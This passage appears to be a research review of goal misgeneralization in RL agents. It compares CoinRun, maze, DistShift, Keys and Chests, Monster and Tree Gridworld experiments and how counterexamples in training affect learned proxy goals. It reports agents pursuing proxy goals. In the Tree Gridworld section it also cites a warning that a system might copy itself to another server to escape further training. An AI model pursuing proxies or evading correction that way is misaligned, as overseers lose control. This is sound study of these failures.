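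The maze also makes it easier to tell whether the mouse just happened to take the cheese on its way to the corner. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so a mouse heading for the corner will cross the cheese if and only if the cheese lies on that route. In CoinRun, hitting a coin can depend on the height of a single jump, so the experiments there needed an invisible coin.

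The experiment leaves open whether the mouse's network could recognize cheese at all, which matters under Shah and colleagues' definition.

### DistShift and the problem of agents that get stuck

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents a grid world called DistShift as another case of goal misgeneralization. The case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). An agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place.

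The agent's policy in this study is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question is about whether a certain object is on a certain square of the agent's three-by-three view. Training adjusts the tree directly, so anyone can read the finished policy. The tree solved the training task, but Marton could see from its questions that it had learned only to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned how to get around lava in the agent's way.

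When Marton changed the positions of the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural network policies failed the same way, but nobody could have predicted their failure by reading them. A tree retrained with random positions solved the changed levels, so the task was possible despite the small field of view.

This could be called goal misgeneralization, because following the wall earned full reward in training, nothing in training counted against it, and the agent still avoided lava in the test. But the DistShift agent got stuck, whereas the CoinRun agent kept crossing difficult levels after the coin moved. Researchers usually illustrate a capability failure with an agent that gets stuck. Shah and colleagues flipped the image that one of their agents received, and it stayed in one spot near the top of the map. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues use a CoinRun agent whose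 view they corrupted by changing the contrast.

The formal test from the 2022 paper would probably also class the DistShift agent as a device. In the grid-world version of that test, a device is a policy that chooses an action based on the type of square in front of it. A tree that checks nearby squares is a somewhat more elaborate policy of the same kind. DistShift also fails one of Langosco and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization, that training be diverse enough to produce robust skills, because its agent trained on a single layout. They expect agents without such diverse training to memorize simple sequences of actions.

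Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a check that could help with cases like this. They test whether their agents still perform well on non-distinguishing levels, and whether agents that lose true reward on distinguishing levels still earn the proxy reward, which the researchers never use in training. For DistShift, one could put the goal elsewhere along the wall and see whether the agent reaches it, then put it in the middle of the room and see whether the agent keeps following the wall. An agent whose goal was to follow the wall would do both. The agent Marton describes got stuck, so capability failure is the better label on present evidence, though the agent could still avoid lava. Under either label, training contained no counterexamples to the rule the agent had learned.

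### How inductive bias broke the tie

In CoinRun and the maze, the intended goal and the proxy worked equally well on every training level, and the tests showed that the learning method favoured position both times. In CoinRun the result held for two algorithms, for networks with and without a memory, and for many random seeds, so it was not an accident of one training run. Both teams used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and other kinds of network might not favour position.

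These experiments can't show that an agent ignored evidence about its goal, because training contained none. A person who watched the CoinRun training levels might well guess that the coin mattered, but only because people already know what coins are for in video games. Placing some coins randomly, or letting the cheese appear in a wider region, adds counterexamples to training, so the experiment can then test whether the agent ignores them.

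The experiments also do not show how often an agent learns the wrong goal when two goals fit its training equally well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They suggest measuring this by taking features that stay fixed in training, varying them at test time, and counting what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. The positions of the coin and the cheese are two such features, and researchers noticed both because the agents failed.

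## Cases without counterexamples where two features mark one object

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, a fixed location was a proxy for the rewarded object. Putting the object somewhere new in every training level removes that proxy, but the object still has several features, such as colour and shape. If every rewarded object is a yellow line, an agent that goes to yellow things and an agent that goes to lines earn the same return in every level.

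### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a second version of their maze, where they replaced the cheese with a yellow line in a random place. Each test maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match the colour or the shape of its training goal, but not both. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, with some runs excluded).

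*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes a similar test. The agent was trained to reach a yellow gem, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

Each training maze held only one object, so α = 0 whichever goal the designers intended, and nothing in training shows which goal that was. In CoinRun, the test levels contain the same coin, so the same reward function still applies. In the yellow-line maze, the reward function covers a single object that doesn't appear in the test. To score the test, someone has to extend the reward to a new object, and the training data fit both extensions equally well.

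Whether the result is a failure therefore depends on what the designers wanted. The 2022 paper calls the agent's choice undesirable if its designers want it to collect lines, and Koch and colleagues add a similar condition to their version, that it is "a gem-collecting agent". If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same agent with the same training would have succeeded 89% of the time.

The experiment is better evidence of inductive bias than of failure, and Koch and colleagues designed it for roughly that purpose. Agents in their other experiments had favoured position, so they built a maze where position didn't help and agents could rely only on visual cues.

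### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reproduce the result and found that shrinking the images sometimes erased the objects. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 before the agent sees it, so each square in the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, is 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

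This weakens the 89% figure, because the agent often couldn't see the red line. If the two objects vanish independently, an agent would see only the gem in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10% and both in 40%. An agent with no preference, which went to whichever object it saw and chose evenly when it saw both, would take the gem in two thirds of the mazes where it saw at least one. The trained agent's 89% is well above that, so it probably did favour the gem, but less strongly than the raw figure suggests.

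Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, always 5×5 and without dead ends, with objects large enough to keep their shapes after the shrinking. They also used pure colours, because the original line and gem were slightly different yellows. Training one agent took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million runs.

The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other, and skill by average run length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random took 96. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

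The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several skilled agents had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem.

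Valuing colour above shape would not by itself make a green line more attractive than a red one. The proposed explanation is that an agent may rely on just one of the three grids of numbers, called channels, in which it receives the red, green and blue parts of each image. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can see a yellow gem and a green line but not a red line, while an agent that relies on the red channel can see the gem and the red line but not the green one.

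To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds. Results for red and green lines became much more alike, which suggests that the textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels, caused much of the difference. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly between them, although many had no strong preference.

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

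Shape probably matters for other agents too. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel but still goes to the line must be using some other difference, such as shape or size. In another batch of 512 agents, trained on a white line, only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, although the gem was exactly the training colour.

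One result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization in 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background. That line appears only in the red channel, and a yellow line and a red gem look equally bright to an agent that uses only that channel, so shape should make the agent prefer the yellow line. But the agents split roughly evenly between the line and the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

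Whatever the mechanism, agents trained with the same environment, reward and method ended up with different goals because their random seeds differed. A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence of which goals a training method tends to produce when α = 0.

### Twelve goals and 276 pairings

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young varied the goal instead of the seed. They made 12 goal objects by combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and trained one agent on each. The agents moved through 8×8 mazes with randomly placed walls. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, and each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1.

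Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, using all eight red and black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents in all. Further agents, many trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze, brought the total to 298.

The test mazes each held two objects. Adding the color green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent did 100 runs with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

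They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An agent's choices might not fit any such scores, because the agent could pick A over B, B over C and C over A. To test the fit, Brown and Young computed scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions matched the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties.

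This consistency is some evidence against capability failure, since an agent that broke down when it saw two objects would have no stable ranking. Training didn't require a stable ranking, because agents trained without a second object never had to choose. Most objects scored below reaching nothing, so the agents didn't chase everything.

Among agents trained on a single goal without a second object, shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The walls were also black, so an agent that went to anything black would have walked into the nearest wall, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. If the proxy "go to black" includes walls, every maze with a wall closer than the goal was a counterexample to it. Agents trained on black objects chose by shape.

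Agents didn't always favour shape over colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Asking whether agents favour colour or shape may be too coarse, because the answer depends on which colour and which shape.

### Goals that persist from an earlier stage

Agents often kept their first goal after training on a second. One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross went to crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. The mazes in the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so an agent with the goal "go to crosses and to blue diamonds" lost no reward, and that stage contained no counterexamples to the goal.

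When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. An agent that already goes to red things earns most of the reward as soon as the second stage begins, which leaves little for training to correct. Order also mattered in these cases, and agents often valued crosses much less when the red cross was the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

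They also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten variables, w. An object's features form a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. A matrix S describes how readily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. The object's value is v = φ · Sw, and when it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v) = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

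The model then simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent reach its goal more often. Each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

where τ is a constant that allows for imperfect training. The factor Sᵀφ means that only the features of the current goal drive learning. The factor 1 − τv falls to zero as v approaches 1/τ, at which point learning stops. If the second goal already has a high value because it shares a feature with the first, the change is small from the start. This is how the model accounts for the agent that learned little about crosses.

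The fitted matrix also predicts how much value spreads to other objects. If w starts at zero (the fitted start is slightly negative), training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%. These percentages follow from the published entries of SSᵀ, which Brown and Young interpret as the network's measure of how similar two objects are.

The model used one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of clear cases. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, measured by KL divergence, was 0.151 overall and 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting, compared with 0.368 for a model that gave every outcome equal probability. Ignoring the first stage of training raised the overall figure to 0.204. Ignoring only the order of the stages barely changed it, so what an agent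 had trained on mattered much more than the order of its training.

### What a distractor rules out

Some of Brown and Young's training mazes contain a second, unrewarded object, which they call a distractor. A distractor can be a counterexample because it can have only one of two features that otherwise always occur together.

Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. An agent whose goal is to reach something red as quickly as possible goes to the ring whenever the ring is nearer. It gets no reward there, and if it stops there, it loses 0.1 reward for every further step. If both objects are placed at random, the ring is at least as near as the cross in slightly more than half the mazes, because of ties. Those mazes are distinguishing for "go to red", so its α is a little over 0.5. α is still zero for "go to crosses", because each maze contains only one cross.

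A blue cross as the distractor would rule out "go to crosses" but not "go to red". A blue ring would rule out neither, though it would count against "go to any object". Since no training stage had more than one distractor, a single stage with a red cross as its goal could provide counterexamples to "go to red" or "go to crosses", but not both.

Brown and Young work out what their model predicts when a distractor is present. Let P_g, P_d and P_0 be the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal, the distractor or neither. Training then moves w in the direction

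(1 − P_g) Sᵀφ_g − P_d Sᵀφ_d

where φ_g and φ_d are the features of the goal and the distractor. If one ignores the way features affect each other in S, the push on each feature is easy to read off. For the red cross and red ring, it is 1 − P_g on "cross", −P_d on "ring" and 1 − P_g − P_d on "red", which equals P_0. If an agent reaches the cross in 50% of runs, the ring in 40% and neither in 10%, the pushes are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. Each is then scaled by how readily that feature gains value.

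In this simplified model, training stops adding value to red once the agent always reaches one of the two objects, but it keeps adding value to crosses as long as the agent sometimes goes to the ring. The distractor doesn't make the agent avoid red, so an agent that has already learned to go to red, for example in an earlier stage, could keep that preference and come to value crosses more.

The evidence that real agents behave this way is indirect. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the behaviour of agents trained with them. The KL divergence was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for equal probabilities. The model's account of distractors is therefore compatible with what the agents did. But none of the alternative models ignores distractors, so the comparison doesn't show how much distractors changed behaviour. The paper charts the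 preferences of each agent trained with a distractor but gives no overall comparison with agents that had the same goals and no distractor. It doesn't establish how much a red ring weakens an agent's preference for red, or whether it makes the agent rely more on crosses.

### Colour in 2022, shape in 2026

The agent in the yellow-line maze favoured colour, while most of Brown and Young's agents favoured shape. All three studies used PPO and convolutional networks but differed in many other ways.

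| Study | Maze | Width of a square in the image | Network | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | 3×3 to 25×25, textured backgrounds | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | Residual convolutional | 200 million | Yellow gem over red line |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | 5×5; textured, black or grey backgrounds | About 13 pixels | Residual convolutional | 10 million with the yellow line | Depended on line colour and seed |
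| Brown and Young | 8×8, black walls | 16 pixels | Three convolutional layers | 3 million per stage | Usually shape |

Image size may partly explain why agents followed colour rather than shape. In the largest of the 2022 mazes, an object took up only a few pixels, enough to show its colour but hardly its shape. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when both shapes were clearly visible.

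Reliance on the green channel may explain why agents seemed to prefer colour in one study and shape in the other. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green channel, so an agent relying on that channel can't respond to the line's shape. Brown and Young's floor can't have been black, because their agents learned to find black objects on it. If it was white, red crosses and blue crosses would both appear in the green channel as dark crosses, so an agent relying on that channel could recognize the shape but couldn't tell the colours apart.

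Neither study tests this directly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came closest by using grey backgrounds, where lines show up in all three colour channels. The difference between red and green lines disappeared again, but the agents also lost much more of their skill, which makes their choices harder to interpret.

Which feature an agent prefers also depends on the particular objects. Langosco and colleagues tried one colour and one pair of shapes. If Brown and Young had trained only on red diamonds, they would also have concluded that agents prefer colour to shape. That example is a single agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much an agent's preference can vary with the seed. But the model fitted to all 298 agents is consistent with the example, with red scoring above diamonds and well below crosses.

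Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks and cite earlier work that found the same bias. The 2022 agent also had a convolutional network and chose colour, so convolution can't be the whole explanation either. The residual design or the much longer training could have made a difference, and Brown and Young suggest that particular features might matter less after far longer training. None of the three studies changes the network while keeping the images and objects the same.

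## Cases where training held evidence against the proxy goal

Keys and Chests, Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld gave the agent some evidence during training about which goal was rewarded. The agent still learned a proxy in all three, though it later recovered in Tree Gridworld. In CoinRun and the yellow-line maze, by contrast, the proxy and the intended goal earned the same return in every training level.

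### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett suggested Keys and Chests in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it for their 2022 paper by adapting Heist, a maze game from the same suite as their other video games. The agent picks up every key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

Barnett planned to make chests plentiful and keys scarce in training, so that an agent going from key to key would nearly always run into a chest on the way. A test with many keys and few chests would then show whether the agent had learned to collect keys regardless of their use. He compared such an agent to people who still crave calories now that food is no longer scarce.

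Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

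An agent that chases the keys shown in its own inventory display is hardly competent, but its mistake is some evidence that it had learned to seek keys, since keys are all the display has in common with the rest of the maze. The agent probably had little chance to learn in training that it couldn't collect these keys, because it would seldom have held several keys for long with so many chests to open.

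### Scarce keys and scarce chests

With k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. In training, there were fewer keys than chests, so an extra key would have allowed one more reward and an extra chest would have made no difference. In the test, there were more keys than chests, so only an extra chest would have allowed another reward.

The table below compares two agents in two levels, one with 3 keys and 10 chests and the other with 10 keys and 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use these numbers in their version of the game. One agent takes each key straight to a chest, and the other collects every key before opening any chests. For simplicity, the next scarce object is always 10 steps away and the next plentiful one is always 4 steps away. Each chest gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, as in the 2022 experiment.

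| Level | Agent | Steps at which chests open | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Uses each key at once | 14, 28, 42 | 2.92 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Collects all keys first | 34, 38, 42 | 2.89 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Uses each key at once | 14, 28, 42 | 2.92 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Collects all keys first | 50, 60, 70 | 2.83 |

Collecting all the keys first lowers the return by about 1% in the level with 3 keys and by only about 3% in the level with 10 keys. The difference becomes large if time runs out. If the episode ends after 45 steps, both agents open all three chests in the 3-key level, but in the 10-key level the agent that collects all the keys first opens none.

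Langosco and colleagues report that their agent's return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. Delay alone probably doesn't explain this. If the agent in the second level used two keys promptly, then collected the eight remaining keys before opening the last chest at step 70, it would lose less than 1% of its return. Unless the real distances were much longer, most of the drop must come from something else, such as episodes in which the agent never reached the last chests. The test mazes may also have had less reward available to begin with. Comparing the agent's return with the best possible return in each kind of maze would show how much of the drop was due to the agent.

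### Why the learned goal has to be a mixture

An agent that pursued only keys would have done badly in training. After picking up its last key, it would have no reason to move, so at least that key would go unused. It would open chests only by running into them, and if it avoided them all it would get no reward. The trained agent got a high return in training, so it must have learned to open chests as well. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

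The agent could learn to value keys, even though keys gave no reward themselves, because each key in the training mazes led to one reward later. Every key the agent saw had a use, even late in an episode. In the level with 3 keys and 10 chests, opening a chest removes one of each, so there are always seven more chests than keys.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that another reason is that the proxy is less sparse than the intended goal. An agent finds a key before every chest it opens, so progress towards keys begins earlier and is easier to detect. They don't test this explanation against others.

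The training mazes therefore contained plenty of evidence that picking up a key earns no reward in itself, but none about the value of a spare key. Only evidence about spare keys would have helped in the test.

### Whether Keys and Chests had counterexamples

Langosco and colleagues contrast Keys and Chests with their perfectly correlated environments, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2022 environments as having α = 0. In their own version of Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call levels with 3 keys and 10 chests "approximately non-distinguishing" and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly distinguishing.

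The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different proxies. If the proxy is "collect keys", every training level is distinguishing (α = 1), because one of the best policies for this proxy takes the shortest route through all the keys and then stands still, which leaves at least one reward unclaimed. These counterexamples worked in the sense that the agent did not learn this goal.

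Applying the same test to the mixed goal requires writing it as a reward function. A simple choice is 1 for each key picked up and 1 for each chest opened. In the example with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent holding a key is 4 steps from a chest and 10 steps from another key. Both are worth 1, so the best policy under the mixed goal always opens the chest first. This is also the best policy for the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing.

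With 10 keys and 3 chests, the next key is 4 steps away and the next chest is 10 steps away. The best policy under the mixed goal collects all 10 keys before it opens a chest. This delays every true reward, or misses all of them if the episode is short, so the level distinguishes the mixed goal from the true goal.

Distances in a real maze are less regular. Even where chests are plentiful, the agent will sometimes be closer to a second key than to a chest, and the mixed goal then favours a small detour. Such a level is distinguishing if C = 0, but the loss is tiny. This is probably why the training levels are only approximately non-distinguishing.

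If a counterexample is any moment at which the two goals give different rewards, every training episode contained several. If a counterexample has to lower the return of an agent that pursues the proxy, the training levels contained many for "collect keys" and next to none for the mixture. The agent learned the mixture, so α close to zero describes this case better. Langosco and colleagues are right that the correlation was imperfect, but the imperfection ruled out "collect keys", which the agent didn't adopt as its goal.

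### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 14×14 grid with 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Monsters chase the agent, and colliding with one gives a reward of −1 unless the agent holds a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can hold up to 10 shields. It sees the whole grid and the number of shields it has.

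Picking up a shield earns no reward, but an agent without one loses reward when monsters attack it. In one run that Shah and colleagues describe, the agent had no shield at step 10 and lost 1 reward to the monsters. It lost another 1 at step 11 and 2 at step 12, when the monsters happened to move twice. In three steps it had lost as much reward as four apples provide. It then picked up a shield, which destroyed a monster on the next step. The best policy is therefore to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

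Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. They used ten random seeds for each episode length and trained each agent for at least 3 billion steps, by which time performance had converged. They then discarded the best and worst seeds and ran each remaining agent for 100 episodes.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy all of them after that. The agents trained on short episodes had hardly ever seen a grid without monsters. When they reached one, they kept collecting shields and took fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests they did so only by accident.

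The 100-step agents never experienced steps 101 to 200 either, so training doesn't have to last as long as the test. The 25-step agents seem to have lacked enough time on a grid without monsters.

### How much the shields cost in training

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a range of goals that fit the short training episodes, from preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring them. These goals produce the same behaviour until the last monster is gone. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* rules out two candidate goals, collecting only apples and collecting only shields, because an agent with either would fail in training. An agent that collects both might do about as well in training as one with the intended goal.

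Another candidate on that list is to collect exactly five shields and then go for apples. This would also succeed in the 200-step test if the agent used each shield on one of the five monsters. A good test score therefore doesn't prove that an agent learned to check whether monsters are present. Starting some episodes with eight monsters would help tell these two goals apart.

The short episodes may have counted only weakly against the proxy. Monsters were "almost always" present, so there must have been some steps without them. Suppose that in one episode out of 20 the last monster dies five steps before the end, and that an agent looking for apples would find one in that time. An agent that goes for shields instead misses that apple, an average loss of 0.05 per episode. In a 200-step test where the monsters are gone by step 25, the same agent could miss up to 35 apples in the remaining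 175 steps, at the same rate of one apple every five steps.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they describe a different situation from the one in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, where a few training levels each cause a substantial loss. The monsters in Monster Gridworld move partly at random, so the agent has some chance of clearing the grid early from many starting layouts. Many levels may therefore distinguish the two goals, but only very slightly. In that case, α could be high with C = 0 but zero with a larger C, even though an agent with the proxy goal would still lose a little return in training.

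The absolute number of counterexamples could have been large. Three billion steps make 120 million episodes of 25 steps. If the monsters disappeared early in 1% of them, each agent had 1.2 million episodes in which collecting another shield was a mistake. The 100-step agents may have seen only a quarter as many episodes, but the monster-free part of each was longer, and more of their return depended on it. The number of counterexamples is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the average return they affect.

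Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agents in the middle of the spectrum because they still collected some apples after the monsters were gone. It is less clear whether a typical agent had a mixed goal, because the published curves average eight seeds. A middling average could come from eight similar agents, or from a few that strongly preferred shields and others that behaved as intended. The experiments with yellow lines and gems showed that seeds can make that much difference.

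In a discussion of the team's post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one team member recalls that they had the mechanism in mind from the start but had to adjust the environment "quite a bit" to produce the result. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. At another stage the agent seemed to wander somewhat randomly, possibly because the grid was so full of objects that planning a route brought little benefit. Because of these adjustments, Monster Gridworld is poor evidence of how common such failures are.

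A reader of the post objected that the agent fails because it lacks the capability to adapt when its environment suddenly changes. The agent can't learn during the test, but it already knows how to reach apples, as it does in training, and it still collects shields far better than chance. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the remaining question is how much tuning the agent would need to stop collecting them. The experiment doesn't measure this directly, because the successful 100-step agents came from separate training runs, not from retraining the 25-step ones.

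### Tree Gridworld

In Monster Gridworld, the agent's own success created the situation that exposed its goal. The same happens in Tree Gridworld, but there the agent never stops learning. Shah and colleagues placed it on a 10×10 grid with ten trees and gave it a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped. There are no episodes, resets or separate test.

New trees grow at random on empty squares, more slowly when few trees are left. If n is the current number of trees and n is less than 10, the probability of a new tree at each step is

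r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

with r_min = 0.000001, r_max = 0.3 and n_max = 10. At n = 10 the fraction would equal 1 and r would be 0.3, so this is the ceiling. With one tree left, r = 0.3 × log 2 / log 11, or about 0.087. With none left, log 1 = 0 and only the minimum remains.

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
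| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 million steps |

Over a long period, an agent can't chop trees faster than they grow. It can get a reward of up to 0.288 per step by keeping about nine trees standing, but almost nothing if it chops them all. The best policy is to chop when trees are plentiful and hold back when they are scarce.

The growth rate falls by about 70% as the number of trees drops from nine to one, then by a factor of nearly 87,000 when the last tree is cut, so the earlier decline gives little warning of the collapse. An agent that has gone from nine trees to five has lost less than a quarter of the growth rate, and may have more than made up for it by chopping faster.

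### Collapse and recovery

Shah and colleagues ran the agent on 256 copies of the grid at once. To follow what it was learning, they took its policy at various points in training and measured its affinity for trees. They ran it for 200 steps on a grid that always held n trees, because a new one appeared as soon as the agent chopped one. Its affinity is

(return of the policy − return of a random policy) / (return of a greedy policy − return of a random policy)

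An affinity of 0 means the agent chops about as many trees as one moving at random, and an affinity of 1 means it chops as many as one that always goes for trees. Measuring affinity separately for each n shows whether the agent holds back when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids had ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. At this stage it was clearly drawn to trees even when only one to three were left, and it soon cleared most grids. Reward then stayed close to zero for a long time.

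A greedy agent easily clears a grid. If the last tree is seven steps away, the formula gives a chance of (1 − 0.087)⁷, or about 53%, that no other tree grows before the agent arrives, so an agent that keeps taking this risk will soon have no trees left.

Eventually the agent's affinity fell to nearly zero when one to three trees were left, and the trees came back. By the end, the agent left the trees almost untouched until there were at least seven, and the grids usually had six to nine. The growth rate at six trees is about 0.243, so by then the agent was giving up little of what the grid could yield. These details come from one run that Shah and colleagues picked at random, but they report the same pattern with other seeds.

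The recovery depended on the minimum growth rate. With a one-in-a-million chance of growth per step in each grid, a tree would appear in one of the 256 empty grids about every 3,900 steps. If the agent chopped that tree, it earned a reward of 1 and faced another long wait, but if it left the tree alone, a second would grow after 11.5 steps on average, and others would follow. The agent could learn from this difference to hold back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum to zero, the agent cleared the grids and never recovered.

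### Counterexamples that arrive with skill

If each level is counted, Tree Gridworld had counterexamples from the beginning, because a policy that chops as fast as possible would use up the trees on any of its grids and lose most of its possible reward. But early in training, the agent could barely find a tree, so it couldn't use them all up. Until it became good at chopping, faster chopping always earned more, and its experience fitted every goal from "chop sustainably" to "chop as fast as possible".

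So training contained counterexamples, in that the proxy loses return on some levels, but the agent had not encountered any of them. In Tree Gridworld, the conflict between the goals emerges only as the agent becomes more skilled. The reverse happens in policy confounding, where agents stop encountering informative situations once they have settled on a route.

Shah and colleagues can speak of goal misgeneralization without a separate test phase because, at each step, they treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data and what it meets next as the new situation. The post on *Goal Misgeneralization* says more generally that the distinction between training and testing "is not crucial". A system that keeps learning can correct a wrong goal only after acting on it. More speculatively, the post warns that a system might put itself beyond the reach of further training,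 for example by running a copy of itself on another server.

The reader who objected to Monster Gridworld saw Tree Gridworld as close to a success, because the agent was a simple learner that had to make the mistake once before it could learn from it, and it did learn. This fairly describes the run with a positive minimum growth rate, but not the variant in which the trees never return, where the agent had no chance to do better after its first mistake.

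It is less clear that the agent had a wrong goal rather than a wrong expectation. An agent whose goal was to collect as much wood as possible in the long run, but which expected trees always to grow back, would have behaved the same way. Nothing in the first part of training contradicted that expectation. The field's definitions depend on behaviour, so they don't separate the two explanations. The same reward function later led the agent to preserve trees, so the agent can't have cleared the grids just because that function made future trees worthless.

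Nobody seems to have confirmed the result independently yet. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes an open-source version of the environment with more complex graphics, built partly on code that Langosco and colleagues released. Its developer had a PPO agent training in it by June 2024 but had not yet tried to reproduce the collapse. Shah and colleagues used V-MPO, so trying to reproduce it with PPO would also test whether the pattern depends on the algorithm.

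### What more training could have changed

Evidence against a proxy goal can be too weak, too rare or too late to prevent an agent from learning it, and each problem calls for different further training. In Keys and Chests, more mazes with scarce keys would hardly have helped, because the mixed goal lost so little return in them and there were never more keys than the agent needed. The agents in Monster Gridworld had already converged after 3 billion steps, but other agents learned the intended goal once their episodes were long enough to include more time without monsters. In Tree Gridworld, further training on the same grids was enough, but only because the trees could grow back.

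## Experiments that vary how many counterexamples training holds

If an agent learns a proxy goal because training contains too little evidence against it, more evidence should eventually lead it to the intended goal. Several teams have tested this by varying the share of training levels that are counterexamples. In some experiments one counterexample in 100,000 levels was enough, while in others agents still pursued the proxy even though nearly every training level was a counterexample.

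### Random coins in CoinRun

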